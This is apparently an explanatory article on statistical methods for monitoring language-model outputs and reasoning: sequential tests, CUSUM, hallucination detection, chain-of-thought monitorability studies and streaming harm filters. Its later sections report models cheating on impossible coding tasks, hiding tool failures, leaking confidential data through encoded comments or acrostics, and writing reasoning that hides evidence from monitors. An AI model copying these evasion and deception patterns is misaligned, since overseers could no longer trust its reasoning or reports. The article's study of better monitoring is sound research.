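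MultiMax, one of the new designs, has several "heads" that each detect a different pattern. It takes each head's highest value over all tokens and adds these up. It missed almost no long attacks, but the version with 20 heads raised a false alarm on 82% of harmless long prompts. The threshold had been chosen on short prompts and was too low for long ones, because a head's highest value tends to be larger when it is taken over a million tokens.

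For further tests, the researchers selected a design that uses attention within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Each token's weight depends only on the tokens in its window, so distant code can't dilute it, and a single odd token affects the result less than it would affect a plain maximum. The researchers also had AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, try about 2,500 designs. The best of these also relied on maxima. It missed 4.8% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.7% of harmless long prompts.

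Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as the rolling window, but made training 22 times as expensive. Using a full language model as the monitor didn't reliably solve the problem either. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of the long attacks. The smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.4% of them, compared with 11.4% of the short ones. Xu also found that a language model's results on short transcripts didn't predict whether it would fail on long ones, so developers have to test a monitor at the lengths it will be used on.

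The rolling-window probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised in a story. Kramár and colleagues warn that many of their results have wide error bars and the differences between their best designs are not statistically significant. They got a lower overall error by using the probe alone for clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini based on this work.

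## Raising the alarm while the model is still writing

A monitor that checks the output as the model writes can stop the model as soon as the evidence of misbehaviour is strong enough, so clear cases need less text than ambiguous ones. But checking repeatedly raises the false alarm rate unless the threshold accounts for it.

### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) described the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test. After each sentence, the monitor adds that sentence's log-likelihood ratio to a running score. It raises an alarm if the score reaches an upper threshold a, clears the output if the score falls to −b, and otherwise reads another sentence. Any text that triggers the alarm is at least exp(a) times as probable under Q as under P, so the false alarm rate is at most exp(−a). By the same argument, the miss rate is at most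 exp(−b).

A result called Wald's identity gives the average amount of text the test needs. The average score when the monitor stops equals the average number of sentences it has read times the average score per sentence. This holds even though the monitor uses the score to decide when to stop, because it can't see the sentences still to come. Under Q, each sentence adds D(Q‖P) on average, and the score at the alarm is about log(1/α). Therefore

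average length to an alarm ≈ log(1/α) / D(Q‖P)

For the sentence checker with α = 1%, this is 4.6/0.144, or about 32 sentences. The true average is about 38 because the mark that triggers the alarm usually pushes the score above the threshold, by about 0.9 nats on average.

When false alarms and misses both have to be rare, Wald's test needs far fewer sentences on average than a monitor that always reads the same number. To get both rates down to one in 1,000, the fixed-length monitor needs about 190 sentences. Wald's test needs an average of about 54 if the source is misbehaving and 97 if it is well behaved.

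Wald's test also largely avoids Hoeffding's trade-off between false alarms and misses. Measured against the average length, its false alarm exponent is D(Q‖P), or 0.144 for the checker, and its miss exponent is D(P‖Q), or 0.071. A fixed-length monitor can reach either exponent only by letting the other fall to zero, and if the two are set equal, both are 0.026. In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whether P or Q is true.

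A live monitor usually can't use the lower threshold, because an output that looks good after 60 sentences may still go wrong. It therefore keeps reading until it raises an alarm or the output ends. With a threshold of 4.6 nats, the checker's monitor catches 52% of misbehaving sources by sentence 30 and 96% by sentence 100. The monitors in the earlier table, which tested only once, at the end, caught 59% and 97.6%. The live monitor has slightly less power but raises most of its alarms well before the hundredth sentence.

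### Why repeated looks need a stricter threshold

Running the fixed-length test for a 1% false alarm rate after every sentence pushes the overall false alarm rate above 1%. The checker would raise an alarm at two marks in the first 15 sentences, three in the first 44, four in the first 83 or five in the first 100. Each individual test has a false alarm rate below 1%, but the chance of at least one false alarm over these 100 sentences is 2.3%, and it keeps rising, very slowly, towards 100% as the text grows.

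Repeated checking raises the checker's false positive rate only a little because marks are rare and come in whole numbers. Medical statisticians faced a worse version of this problem in clinical trials, where researchers wanted to look at the results before all the patients had been treated. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's calculation that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% false positive rate to nearly 20%. Keeping the overall rate at 5% over ten looks required a limit of 1.07% at each look. Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives an example from website testing in which running a 5% test after every observation raises the false positive rate to 26.1%.

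Stricter limits of this kind work if the number of looks is known beforehand. The length of the output isn't known while the model is still writing, so a monitor needs a limit that holds for any number of looks.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An e-process is a running score M that is never negative and whose average under P is at most 1 no matter when the monitor chooses to stop. The likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) of the text so far is the main example. Another is the wealth of the gambler described earlier, who here starts with one unit of money, never borrows, and bets against P at odds that are fair if P is true.

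By Ville's inequality, if P is true, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To prove this, suppose the monitor stops when M first reaches 1/α. The average of M when it stops is at most 1. Outputs that trigger the alarm contribute at least 1/α times their probability to that average, so their probability can't exceed α. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the result as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once.

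The threshold log(1/α) in Wald's test therefore keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α, however often the monitor looks. As with a single look, this holds for dependent text if the monitor uses the conditional probabilities.

The limit is often stricter than necessary. For a likelihood ratio, the average of M at the alarm or the end of the output, whichever comes first, is exactly 1, so

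false alarm rate = (1 − share of the average from outputs without an alarm) / (average of M at a false alarm)

When the checker raises a false alarm, M averages about 210 instead of 100, so the false alarm rate is about 0.5% however long the text is. The first part also matters for short outputs, because many end while M is still below the threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) proves a general equation of this kind, with an extra term for scores whose expected value falls over time.

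E-processes can also handle an unknown Q. The average of several e-processes is itself an e-process, so a monitor can average the likelihood ratios for different kinds of misbehaviour. In the earlier example, the likelihood ratio of a monitor tuned to a 10% marking rate tended to fall when the true rate was 3%. If a monitor averages the ratios for 3% and 10%, its log ratio is at most log 2, or about 0.7 nats, below that of a monitor tuned to the true rate. It detects the 3% source after about 400 sentences on average, and needs only about five more sentences than the monitor tuned to 10% to detect the 10% source.

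Ram and Ramdas (2026) show in *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes* that every sequential test with a false alarm rate of at most α is equivalent to some e-process with a threshold of 1/α, so we lose nothing by considering only such scores. They also show how to build a useful score from alarms alone. A developer runs tests with false alarm limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and adds (6/π²) · 2ᵏ/k² to the score when the kth test raises an alarm. Under P, the kth test adds at most (6/π²)/k² on average, and these amounts sum to 1. If the tests raise their alarms as fast as possible in the long run, the combined score also grows at the best possible rate.

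### Learning the likelihood ratio from examples

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents, which carry out a task in steps such as reasoning or calling a tool. A second model, the verifier, scores each step. The monitor must decide from the scores so far whether the run will end in a wrong answer. Here P is the distribution of score sequences in runs that end in a correct answer, and Q is their distribution in the other runs.

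Neither distribution is known, so E-valuator learns their ratio from labelled runs. At each step, a simple classifier estimates the probability of a wrong answer from all the scores up to that point. By Bayes' rule, converting this probability to odds and dividing by the odds before any scores were seen gives the likelihood ratio.

An estimated ratio is not an exact e-process, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply to it. E-valuator therefore uses a separate calibration set of successful runs to choose its alarm threshold. It records each run's highest ratio and picks a threshold that only a share α of such runs should exceed, with a margin for the sample size. A run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest ratio exceeds the threshold, so this threshold accounts for checking at every step. The method also works when runs differ in length and scores depend on one another, provided new runs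 resemble the calibration runs.

The results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, show what each part contributes. The developer's limit on false alarms was 40%.

| Monitor | False alarms | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, uncalibrated threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Learned ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Learned ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
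| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator caught far more than the other monitors that stayed within the false-alarm limit. The monitor in the last row raised less than a third of the false alarms allowed, perhaps because the verifier's scores took few distinct values, so the comparison with it is not quite even.

E-valuator also stopped bad runs earlier. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it stopped them after an average of 5.5 steps with a 30% limit, while the alternatives took at least 6.8. In another comparison on MATH, E-valuator cut token use to 84% of the usual amount and lowered the agent's accuracy from 57% to 49%. The other monitors needed more than 98% of the usual tokens for a similar accuracy.

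These false alarm limits are far too loose for most safety monitors, and stricter limits need more data. Sadhuka and colleagues found a few hundred calibration runs sufficient in their experiments, but for a 1% limit their formula requires at least 765 successful runs just to set the threshold. With fewer, the procedure returns an infinite threshold and the monitor never raises an alarm.

### A single calibrated threshold

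Schirmer and colleagues use a monitor that doesn't need the learned ratio. It raises an alarm the first time a verifier's estimate of how likely the output is to be safe falls below a fixed threshold, which they also set on labelled outputs. One version keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version does so with high probability for the particular set the developer has.

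They compared these with two versions of E-valuator, one using Ville's threshold and one using the calibrated threshold. The first test used MATH solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and from Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The single threshold raised its correct alarms about halfway through the solution. The E-valuator monitors tended to catch more wrong solutions, but much later. At strict false alarm limits, the version with Ville's threshold caught the most, but on Mistral's solutions it exceeded its limits of 5% and 10%.

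E-valuator with the calibrated threshold caught the most in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies, while the simple thresholds caught the most on FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges with harm labels. The simple thresholds raised alarms earlier on both datasets.

The earlier alarms are weaker evidence for the simple threshold than they appear, because the average delay covers only the outputs that a monitor caught. If two monitors catch the same 60 outputs halfway through, and one also catches 20 more at the very end, that monitor's average delay rises from 50% to 62.5% of the output, although it is never slower than the other. Schirmer and colleagues also measure the delay from the start of the output, so it includes any good text before the first error.

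In theory, the two designs should behave alike. An ideal verifier outputs the true probability of misbehaviour given all the text so far. If the prior is the same for every prompt, that probability increases with the likelihood ratio, so applying a single threshold to it is equivalent to Wald's test. The learned ratio can improve detection only by correcting the verifier's flaws, such as scores that drift as the text gets longer, and errors in estimating the ratio can make detection worse.

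The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice between these rules. On FineHarm, where the verifier was a filter trained to judge unfinished text, power came close to 100%. It stayed below 80% on the provoked conversations, where the verifier was the general-purpose safety model Llama Guard. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier for Mistral's solutions with the model's own token probabilities, power at a 30% false alarm rate fell from over 90% to around 50%.

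A calibrated threshold can limit misses instead of false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest swapping P and Q to do this, but the swapped test gathers evidence that an output is good. An output counts as suspicious only if that evidence never reaches the threshold, so the alarm can't be raised until the output is finished.

### Misbehaviour that begins partway

Wald's test assumes that the source misbehaves from the first sentence or not at all. Suppose instead that a model starts misbehaving after 500 good sentences. By then, the checker's score has fallen to about −36 nats. The misbehaviour has to cancel that drop before it can trigger an alarm, which takes about 280 sentences on average.

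The remedy is never to let the score fall below zero. This is the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), with an alarm when Sₜ reaches h

Here ℓₜ is the log-likelihood ratio of sentence t, and S₀ = 0. Suppose h is 4.6, and the checker marks nothing in the first 40 sentences. Each unmarked sentence would lower the score by 0.095, but the score can't fall below zero, so it stays there. A mark on sentence 41 raises it to 2.30. Four unmarked sentences lower it to 1.92, and a mark on sentence 46 raises it to 4.22. Two more unmarked sentences lower it to 4.03, and a mark on sentence 49 raises it to 6.34, which triggers the alarm. The average wait is at most about 38 sentences, wherever the misbehaviour begins.

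The CUSUM score equals the largest total log-likelihood ratio of any stretch of text that ends at the current sentence, or zero if every such total is negative. In effect, the monitor tests every possible starting point while storing only one number. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate the rule with normally distributed data whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. The shift can't be seen in a plot of the data, but CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112.

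On an endless good text, CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. Its false alarms are therefore measured differently, by the average number of tokens (or sentences) before one occurs. A threshold of h = log γ guarantees that this average is at least γ.

To see why, imagine that a new gambler arrives before every token, puts down one unit and bets against P from then on. If P is true, all the bets are fair, so the gamblers' expected total wealth after t tokens is t. CUSUM reaches log γ only when the most successful gambler has at least γ, so it can't raise the alarm before the total reaches γ, which takes at least γ tokens on average. A monitor can also raise the alarm when the total itself reaches a threshold, which is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule.

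### Lorden's bound on the delay

After misbehaviour begins, the CUSUM score rises by D(Q‖P) per token on average and has to reach log γ. Its average delay is therefore about

log γ / D(Q‖P)

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proved that no rule with the same γ can have a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM in the limit of rare false alarms. The worst case combines the least favourable starting point for the misbehaviour with the least favourable text before it. Later work showed that a slight variant of CUSUM minimises this delay exactly when observations are independent. For the checker, one false alarm per 10,000 sentences implies a delay of about 64 sentences.

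When false alarms are frequent, a monitor can detect misbehaviour sooner than the formula predicts. If γ is 100 sentences, for example, the formula gives the checker a delay of 32 sentences. But a monitor that raises an alarm at every mark detects misbehaviour at the tenth bad sentence on average, with one false alarm per 100 good sentences.

Xie and colleagues report that the theory extends to dependent observations if the long-run average of ℓₜ after the change replaces D(Q‖P). This average must converge to a positive number from every possible starting point, so the result doesn't cover misbehaviour whose evidence fades after a few tokens.

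CUSUM takes little enough compute to run while a model is reasoning. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) used it in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to detect when a model had settled on an answer and could stop. At each step, they prompted the model for a provisional answer and measured its uncertainty, which tends to drop abruptly once the model has settled. Their method saved 11.1% of the tokens and reached 63.1% accuracy, compared with 59.8% and 58.7% for two other stopping methods. The change they detected usually lasts until the end of the reasoning, as the theory behind CUSUM assumes.

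The unit can also be a whole conversation. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes scoring each interaction with a deployed model for safety or accuracy and watching for a lasting shift, for instance after a software update. The developer can respond to such an alarm by auditing or recalibrating the system, but it comes too late to stop the reply that a user is reading.

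### Detecting the start of a hallucination

Itkin applied the theory within a single output to measure how quickly a monitor can react when a model begins to hallucinate. The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The training set has about 1.98 million tokens and the test set about 341,000, of which 4.2% are hallucinated.

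Itkin modelled the labels as a Markov chain with two states, faithful and hallucinated. The chance that a hallucination begins at the next token is 0.44%, the hazard from the first section. The token after a hallucinated one is also hallucinated with a probability of 90.7%, so a hallucinated passage averages about 11 tokens. Letting the probabilities depend on two, three or four earlier labels improved the fit by less than 0.35% per added label.

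The detectors received 33 measurements for each token, but not the labels. The measurements included statistics of the text, the model's token probabilities, and another system's judgement of whether a statement follows from the source. Itkin estimated that their distributions diverge by about 3.5 nats per token between hallucinated and faithful text. With γ = 100, Lorden's formula then gives a minimum detection delay of 4.6/3.5, or 1.3 tokens.

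None of the real detectors came close, as the results at γ = 100 show.

| Detector | Average delay for onsets it caught | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, each token separately | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, threshold on its output | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM on its output | 11.5 | 24% |

The recurrent network reads the tokens in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. Itkin interprets it as a learned version of CUSUM, because training pushes its output towards a log-likelihood ratio. According to the paper's summary, every detector caught less than a third of onsets, but its table shows that the trees caught 40%. If each missed onset is counted as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the output, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

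Most of the improvement over the linear detector came from judging single tokens better. Replacing that detector with the trees cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the trees cut it by another 4.5. The recurrent network's memory cut it by a further 1.9, which could be due to chance.

### Where the evidence goes

Itkin also calculated how much of the 3.5 nats the learned score actually uses. Suppose each token changes the CUSUM score by Y, and let ω be the positive number for which exp(ωY) averages 1 under P. Then exp(ω × score) behaves like a likelihood ratio, and the mean time to a false alarm grows like exp(ωh). The monitor needs a threshold of (log γ)/ω, and the score climbs to it at the average rate of Y under Q. The delay is therefore about

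log γ / (ω × average of Y under Q)

The denominator is the score's information rate, which equals D(Q‖P) for the true log-likelihood ratio and is at most D(Q‖P) for any other score. For the recurrent network, ω was 0.95 and Y averaged 0.82 on hallucinated tokens, which gives a rate of 0.78 nats per token. This is 4.5 times smaller than 3.5 and raises the predicted delay from 1.3 tokens to 5.9.

The actual delay was about twice as long again. The formula treats successive scores as independent, but neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94. The standard correction for correlation gives 126 tokens, which is still wrong. It assumes that detection takes much longer than the correlations last, and here they last about 22 tokens.

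Attempts to recover the lost information mostly failed. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes ω and the average of Y in opposite directions, so the rate stays the same. Reshaping the scores raised the rate by only 12%. Itkin also had a model answer each prompt five more times and measured how far the new answers contradicted each sentence. This added an estimated 0.83 nats of divergence to the measurements, but a retrained detector was no faster. One likely reason is that hallucinated and faithful tokens differ more in the spread of the measurements than in their averages, and a score that drifts upwards mainly detects differences in averages.

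### How firm is the floor of 1.3 tokens?

The 3.5 nats figure assumes that the measurements are independent and follow bell curves. Itkin calls this the wrong model for these data, and a CUSUM detector built on it took about 41 tokens, longer than the linear detector. If the model were right, the CUSUM detector should have come close to the floor. An estimate that doesn't assume bell curves gives 2.8 nats, which raises the floor to 1.6 tokens and reduces the loss of information from 4.5-fold to 3.6-fold.

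Both estimates treat each token's measurements as new evidence. Several of these measurements are averages or totals over earlier tokens, so they partly repeat information available at the previous token. Itkin accepts that the true floor is probably higher for this reason, but concludes that the gap between the detectors and the floor is at least as large as reported. A higher floor would be closer to the detectors, making the gap smaller than reported. Lorden's formula is also not guaranteed to be a floor at γ = 100, as the monitor that raises an alarm at every mark showed.

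A more basic problem is that the bound assumes the change lasts. A hallucination continues from one token to the next with probability 90.7%, so about 39% of hallucinated passages end within five tokens, before the learned score has accumulated the 4.6 nats it needs on average. Only about a third last 12 tokens or more, so an alarm after 11 or 12 tokens often comes when the false claim is already complete. Xie and colleagues treat detecting a temporary change as a fundamentally different problem, in which the aim is to raise the alarm before the change ends.

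The evidence may be concentrated even more than the labels suggest. Itkin cites a finding by Snel and colleagues that detectors recognise the first token of a hallucination with an AUROC of about 0.8, but later tokens with only about 0.5, which is chance. CUSUM would then have little evidence to accumulate. The older Shewhart rule might be better, since it judges each observation alone and has the highest chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs.

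One false alarm per 100 tokens is also far too many for outputs of about 120 tokens. If false alarms came at random, about 70% of outputs without any hallucination would trigger at least one. A 1% rate per output requires a γ of about 10,000, as noted earlier, which doubles log γ to 9.2 nats. The delay given by Lorden's formula then rises to 2.6 tokens. The predicted delay for the learned score rises to about 12 tokens, which is longer than the average hallucinated passage even without the extra factor of two for correlation.

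Such frequent false alarms also make the share of onsets caught hard to interpret. Itkin counts an onset as caught if the alarm comes at any later point in the output, even after the hallucinated passage has ended, and as missed if the alarm comes before it. Suppose a typical output has 50 tokens before the onset and 75 after it. A monitor that ignored the text and had a 1% chance of raising an alarm at each token would catch 32% of onsets, with an average delay of 32 tokens, almost exactly the linear detector's result. The recurrent network's shorter delays show that it reacts to hallucinations, but it doesn't catch a larger share of onsets than this random alarm would.

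## What measurements on real models show about length

Itkin's delays measure how soon an alarm comes after a model starts to misbehave. To measure how the miss rate falls with length, a researcher would collect good outputs and outputs with one kind of misbehaviour, cut each one off at a series of lengths, and give the monitor only the text before the cut. At each length, the researcher would set the monitor's threshold to give the same false alarm rate, say 1%, and plot the miss rate on a logarithmic scale against length. The same outputs appear at every length, so only the amount of text changes.

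The shape of the curve would show how the evidence arrives. The table gives the miss rates of three sentence checkers from earlier sections, each with a false alarm rate of at most 1%.

| Sentences | Weak marks | Decisive marks | Weak marks, with a fifth of bad responses unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 35% | 79% |
| 30 | 41% | 4% | 53% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 0.003% | 22% |

On a logarithmic scale, the curve for weak marks gets steeper as the text grows, because the allowance for good outputs that look bad by chance matters less. The curve for decisive marks is a straight line from the first sentence of the text. The last curve levels off near 20%.

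Measuring such a curve takes a lot of data. If the true miss rate is 1%, a test with 400 misbehaving outputs will produce about four misses, and the estimate could easily be off by half. Published studies carry out parts of this experiment. OpenAI's studies of written reasoning vary the length but not the allowed false alarm rate. Tests of streaming filters cut the same text at many points but mostly report one combined score. A study of sabotage fixes the false alarm rate but pools results from early and late steps.

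### OpenAI's monitorability score

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) measured how well a monitor can predict what a model is doing from what it writes, especially its reasoning. The work included 13 evaluations across 24 environments, according to OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

Some of the tests change the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. For example, the prompt may add that a professor chose D. A model might choose D anyway, so a single D answer doesn't prove that the hint mattered. Suppose the model chooses D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint then explains at least 60 of every 85 D answers, or 71%. A monitor gets the full score for power if it reports the hint's influence in at least 71% of those D answers.

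Other tests use mathematics and physics problems with hard-to-guess answers and only a few known routes to a solution. A model that answers correctly has almost certainly taken one of those routes, so the monitor should find it in the reasoning. A model that answers incorrectly may still have taken one, so Guan and colleagues had no sound negative cases and set the false alarm rate to zero.

In the remaining tests, the researchers can tell whether the behaviour occurred without reading the model's reasoning. In one, the coding task is impossible, so a model whose code passes the task's tests must have cheated.

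The score, called g-mean², is the power multiplied by one minus the false alarm rate. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25. The geometric mean of two numbers is never above their ordinary average, so a score of g on tests of the last kind means the smallest possible average error is at most 1 − √g. For example, a score of 0.81 means that this error is at most 10%.

The score doesn't give an error exponent, because very different false alarm rates can produce the same value. A monitor with 80% power and 10% false alarms scores 0.72, and so does one with 73% power and 1% false alarms. An alarm from the first multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 8, while an alarm from the second multiplies them by 73.

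Guan and colleagues ran several models at different levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. The score tended to rise with the length of the reasoning. They describe monitorability as "generally quite low" when the monitor sees only short reasoning or only the model's actions, and as "quite high" at medium to high effort. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only the actions and final answer, and one that read everything generally did best.

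In one experiment, they also divided the score by the number of reasoning tokens. This ratio resembles a rate of evidence but can mislead because the score can't exceed 1. The sentence checker's power is 59% at 30 sentences and 97.6% at 100, so its power per sentence halves even though each sentence carries the same evidence.

### What else changes when reasoning gets longer

Besides adding text, a higher effort setting may change which problems the model solves, which tasks it cheats on and how it explains itself. The tests count only runs in which the behaviour occurred, so they compare different sets of runs at low and high effort. Guan and colleagues chose a score that doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, but it can still rise if a larger share of the cases are easy to spot.

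Some misbehaviour also needs more reasoning than other misbehaviour. In a set of tests called Flaky-tools, the model can't complete its task because information is missing or its tools fail, and it misbehaves by hiding this. Claiming success takes no planning, and Guan and colleagues found cases there in which the reasoning showed no sign of the misbehaviour. In the other tests with independently established behaviour, the only misses they found seemed to be labelling errors, and low scores came mostly from false alarms. A higher score on those tests could therefore mean fewer false alarms rather than fewer misses. The researchers did not set the monitor's threshold for a fixed false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, leaving that to future work.

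Evidence can also disappear while the length stays the same. Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The reasoning became much shorter, which accounted for most of the fall in the score. Partway through training the length stabilised, but the score kept falling, and some of the reasoning came to consist of single filler words such as "Weasel". *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proves that monitoring reasoning can work only if the reasoning carries information about the output that the prompt does not, so monitoring should fail on filler, which carries no such information at any length.

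An experiment with follow-up questions comes closest to adding text while holding the original output fixed. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it something like "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the resulting reasoning. OpenAI reports that this generally raised the score, especially when the original reasoning was short, and that asking repeatedly raised it further. Giving the monitor only the model's new answers helped less. Since the original output didn't change, the improvement must come from the added text. But the questions were directly about the misbehaviour, so a thousand more tokens of ordinary reasoning might help much less.

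OpenAI found that a smaller model with high reasoning effort can nearly match the capability of a larger model with low effort and be easier to monitor, but its longer reasoning takes more computation. Because this comparison also changes the model, it can't isolate the effect of length either.

### GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning

OpenAI later compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at matched lengths. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra at most lengths, though the gap narrowed when the reasoning was long. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, sometimes none, and often left out or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed.

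When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of similar length, the gap largely closed in three environments: SHADE-Arena, which tests for hidden side tasks; impossible coding tasks; and medical questions with a piece of evidence added. Astra remained harder to monitor in two other environments. One of them adds a patient's own opinion to a medical question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, so extra length added no sign of the opinion's influence.

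On the impossible coding tasks, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol at short matched lengths, partly because of wording. Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more often said that it was bypassing a constraint.

Matching on length removes one confounder but introduces another, effort setting. Astra's reasoning is much shorter than Sol's at medium effort, so reasoning of equal length will often come from a higher effort setting for Astra. The comparison still supports the modest conclusion that much of the loss came from missing text and some from text that revealed less.

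A monitor that saw only actions and final answers scored higher on Astra than on Sol because a few strange-looking lines exposed Astra's misbehaviour. In one SHADE-Arena task, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments in a web page, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and picture captions.

### Control over the reasoning text

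A model that could control its reasoning could also keep those lines out. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tests this ability by giving a model a problem and an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain keywords. The frontier models in that study, which came out before Astra, followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time and did worse when they reasoned for longer.

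Astra is much better at this. OpenAI reports that, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Britain's AISI also tested Astra and measured 93%, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI too found that control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

Length could matter here because the risk of a slip accumulates. Suppose each token carries the same small risk, and one slip breaks the instruction. A model that gets through 1,000 tokens without a slip 60.9% of the time would then get through 3,000 tokens 23% of the time (0.609³) and 10,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. If a slip also reveals a hidden plan, the monitor's miss rate falls exponentially with length, as it does for the checker with decisive marks.

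Slips in real reasoning are probably not so evenly spread. In OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.5 breaks the instruction at once by discussing whether to follow it, while Astra complies from the first word. OpenAI found that Astra can now follow complicated instructions over very long reasoning. If some runs fail immediately and others hardly ever fail, the miss rate levels off as the output grows longer instead of continuing to fall. Following an instruction about capital letters is also only a proxy for hiding a plan.

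Models can solve some problems without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read. AISI estimated that Astra can do this with a 50% success rate on competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes. The figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, AISI notes, which would inflate its result. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

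### Filters that stop harmful text early

Streaming filters, which check a response as the model generates it, produce data closer to the ideal curve because they classify the same response at many lengths. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built one from small language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It labels each new token as harmful or not and stops the response once it has labelled k tokens harmful, where k is between 1 and 10.

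They trained and tested it on FineHarm, the collection that Schirmer and colleagues also used. To label individual words, they had a language model pick out the harmful sentences, then marked every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful. By these labels, about a third of the words in harmful responses are harmful, and they are spread roughly evenly from beginning to end.

The filter's macro F1 was between 0.956 and 0.979, depending on the filter's size. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for harmful responses and one for good responses. The F1 for harmful responses combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful responses caught. On average, the filter stopped a harmful response after 18% of its tokens, or roughly four sentences, since harmful responses in the collection average about 21 sentences.

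The filter in these two results reads good responses to the end and harmful ones until it stops them, so its accuracy is not that of a monitor that reads only the first 18% of every response. It caught about half of the harmful responses in the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% in the first 30%. A monitor that had to decide after 18% would therefore miss between a fifth and a half of them.

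The early alarms also don't show that the first few sentences contain all the evidence, because the filter receives the prompt too. In FineHarm, nearly 99% of harmful responses answer a harmful prompt, but only 37% of harmless responses do. A harmful prompt therefore multiplies the odds of a harmful response by 2.6, and a harmless prompt divides them by 50, before the model has written a word. The opening words may then provide much of the remaining evidence, since safety-trained models differ most from unsafe ones at the start of a response, where a refusal usually appears. A test on harmful prompts alone would show how much the filter's accuracy depends on the response itself.

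At the chosen thresholds, the largest filter missed 2.8% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. Macro F1 looks high partly because 44% of the responses in FineHarm are harmful. If one response in 10,000 were harmful, only about 0.4% of this filter's alarms would be correct.

A fixed k also makes false alarms more likely as responses get longer. Suppose the filter wrongly labels one harmless token in 1,000, independently of the others, and k is 5. A harmless response of 400 tokens then has a 0.006% chance of triggering an alarm, but one of 4,000 tokens has a 37% chance. A developer would have to raise k for longer responses, or let the count fall after harmless text, as CUSUM does. Google's probes for Gemini had a similar problem when thresholds chosen on short prompts were applied to very long ones.

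### Alarms that later text would have cancelled

Reading only the beginning of a response can also cause false alarms. An account of how a scam works may look like instructions for running one until the writer explains how to avoid it.

Li and colleagues tested classifiers that had been trained on complete responses but had to judge unfinished ones. Their 7-billion-parameter classifier raised false alarms on 6.7% of good responses when it read each response once, at the end. When it judged the text after every token, the false-alarm rate rose to 36.8% and the miss rate fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. They attribute the change to the mismatch between training and use, though repeated checking probably contributes too.

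*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several newer systems under two rules. The first uses only the score at the last token, while the second, continuous checking, counts a response as harmful if the score crosses the threshold at any point. For SIREN, a classifier designed for whole responses, the F1 on one benchmark was 0.79 at the last token but only 0.56 with continuous checking. Continuous checking keeps every alarm raised at the last token and can only add more, so the drop must come from harmless responses that the classifier flagged partway through but scored as safe by the end. Some of those early alarms may have been random fluctuations in the score.

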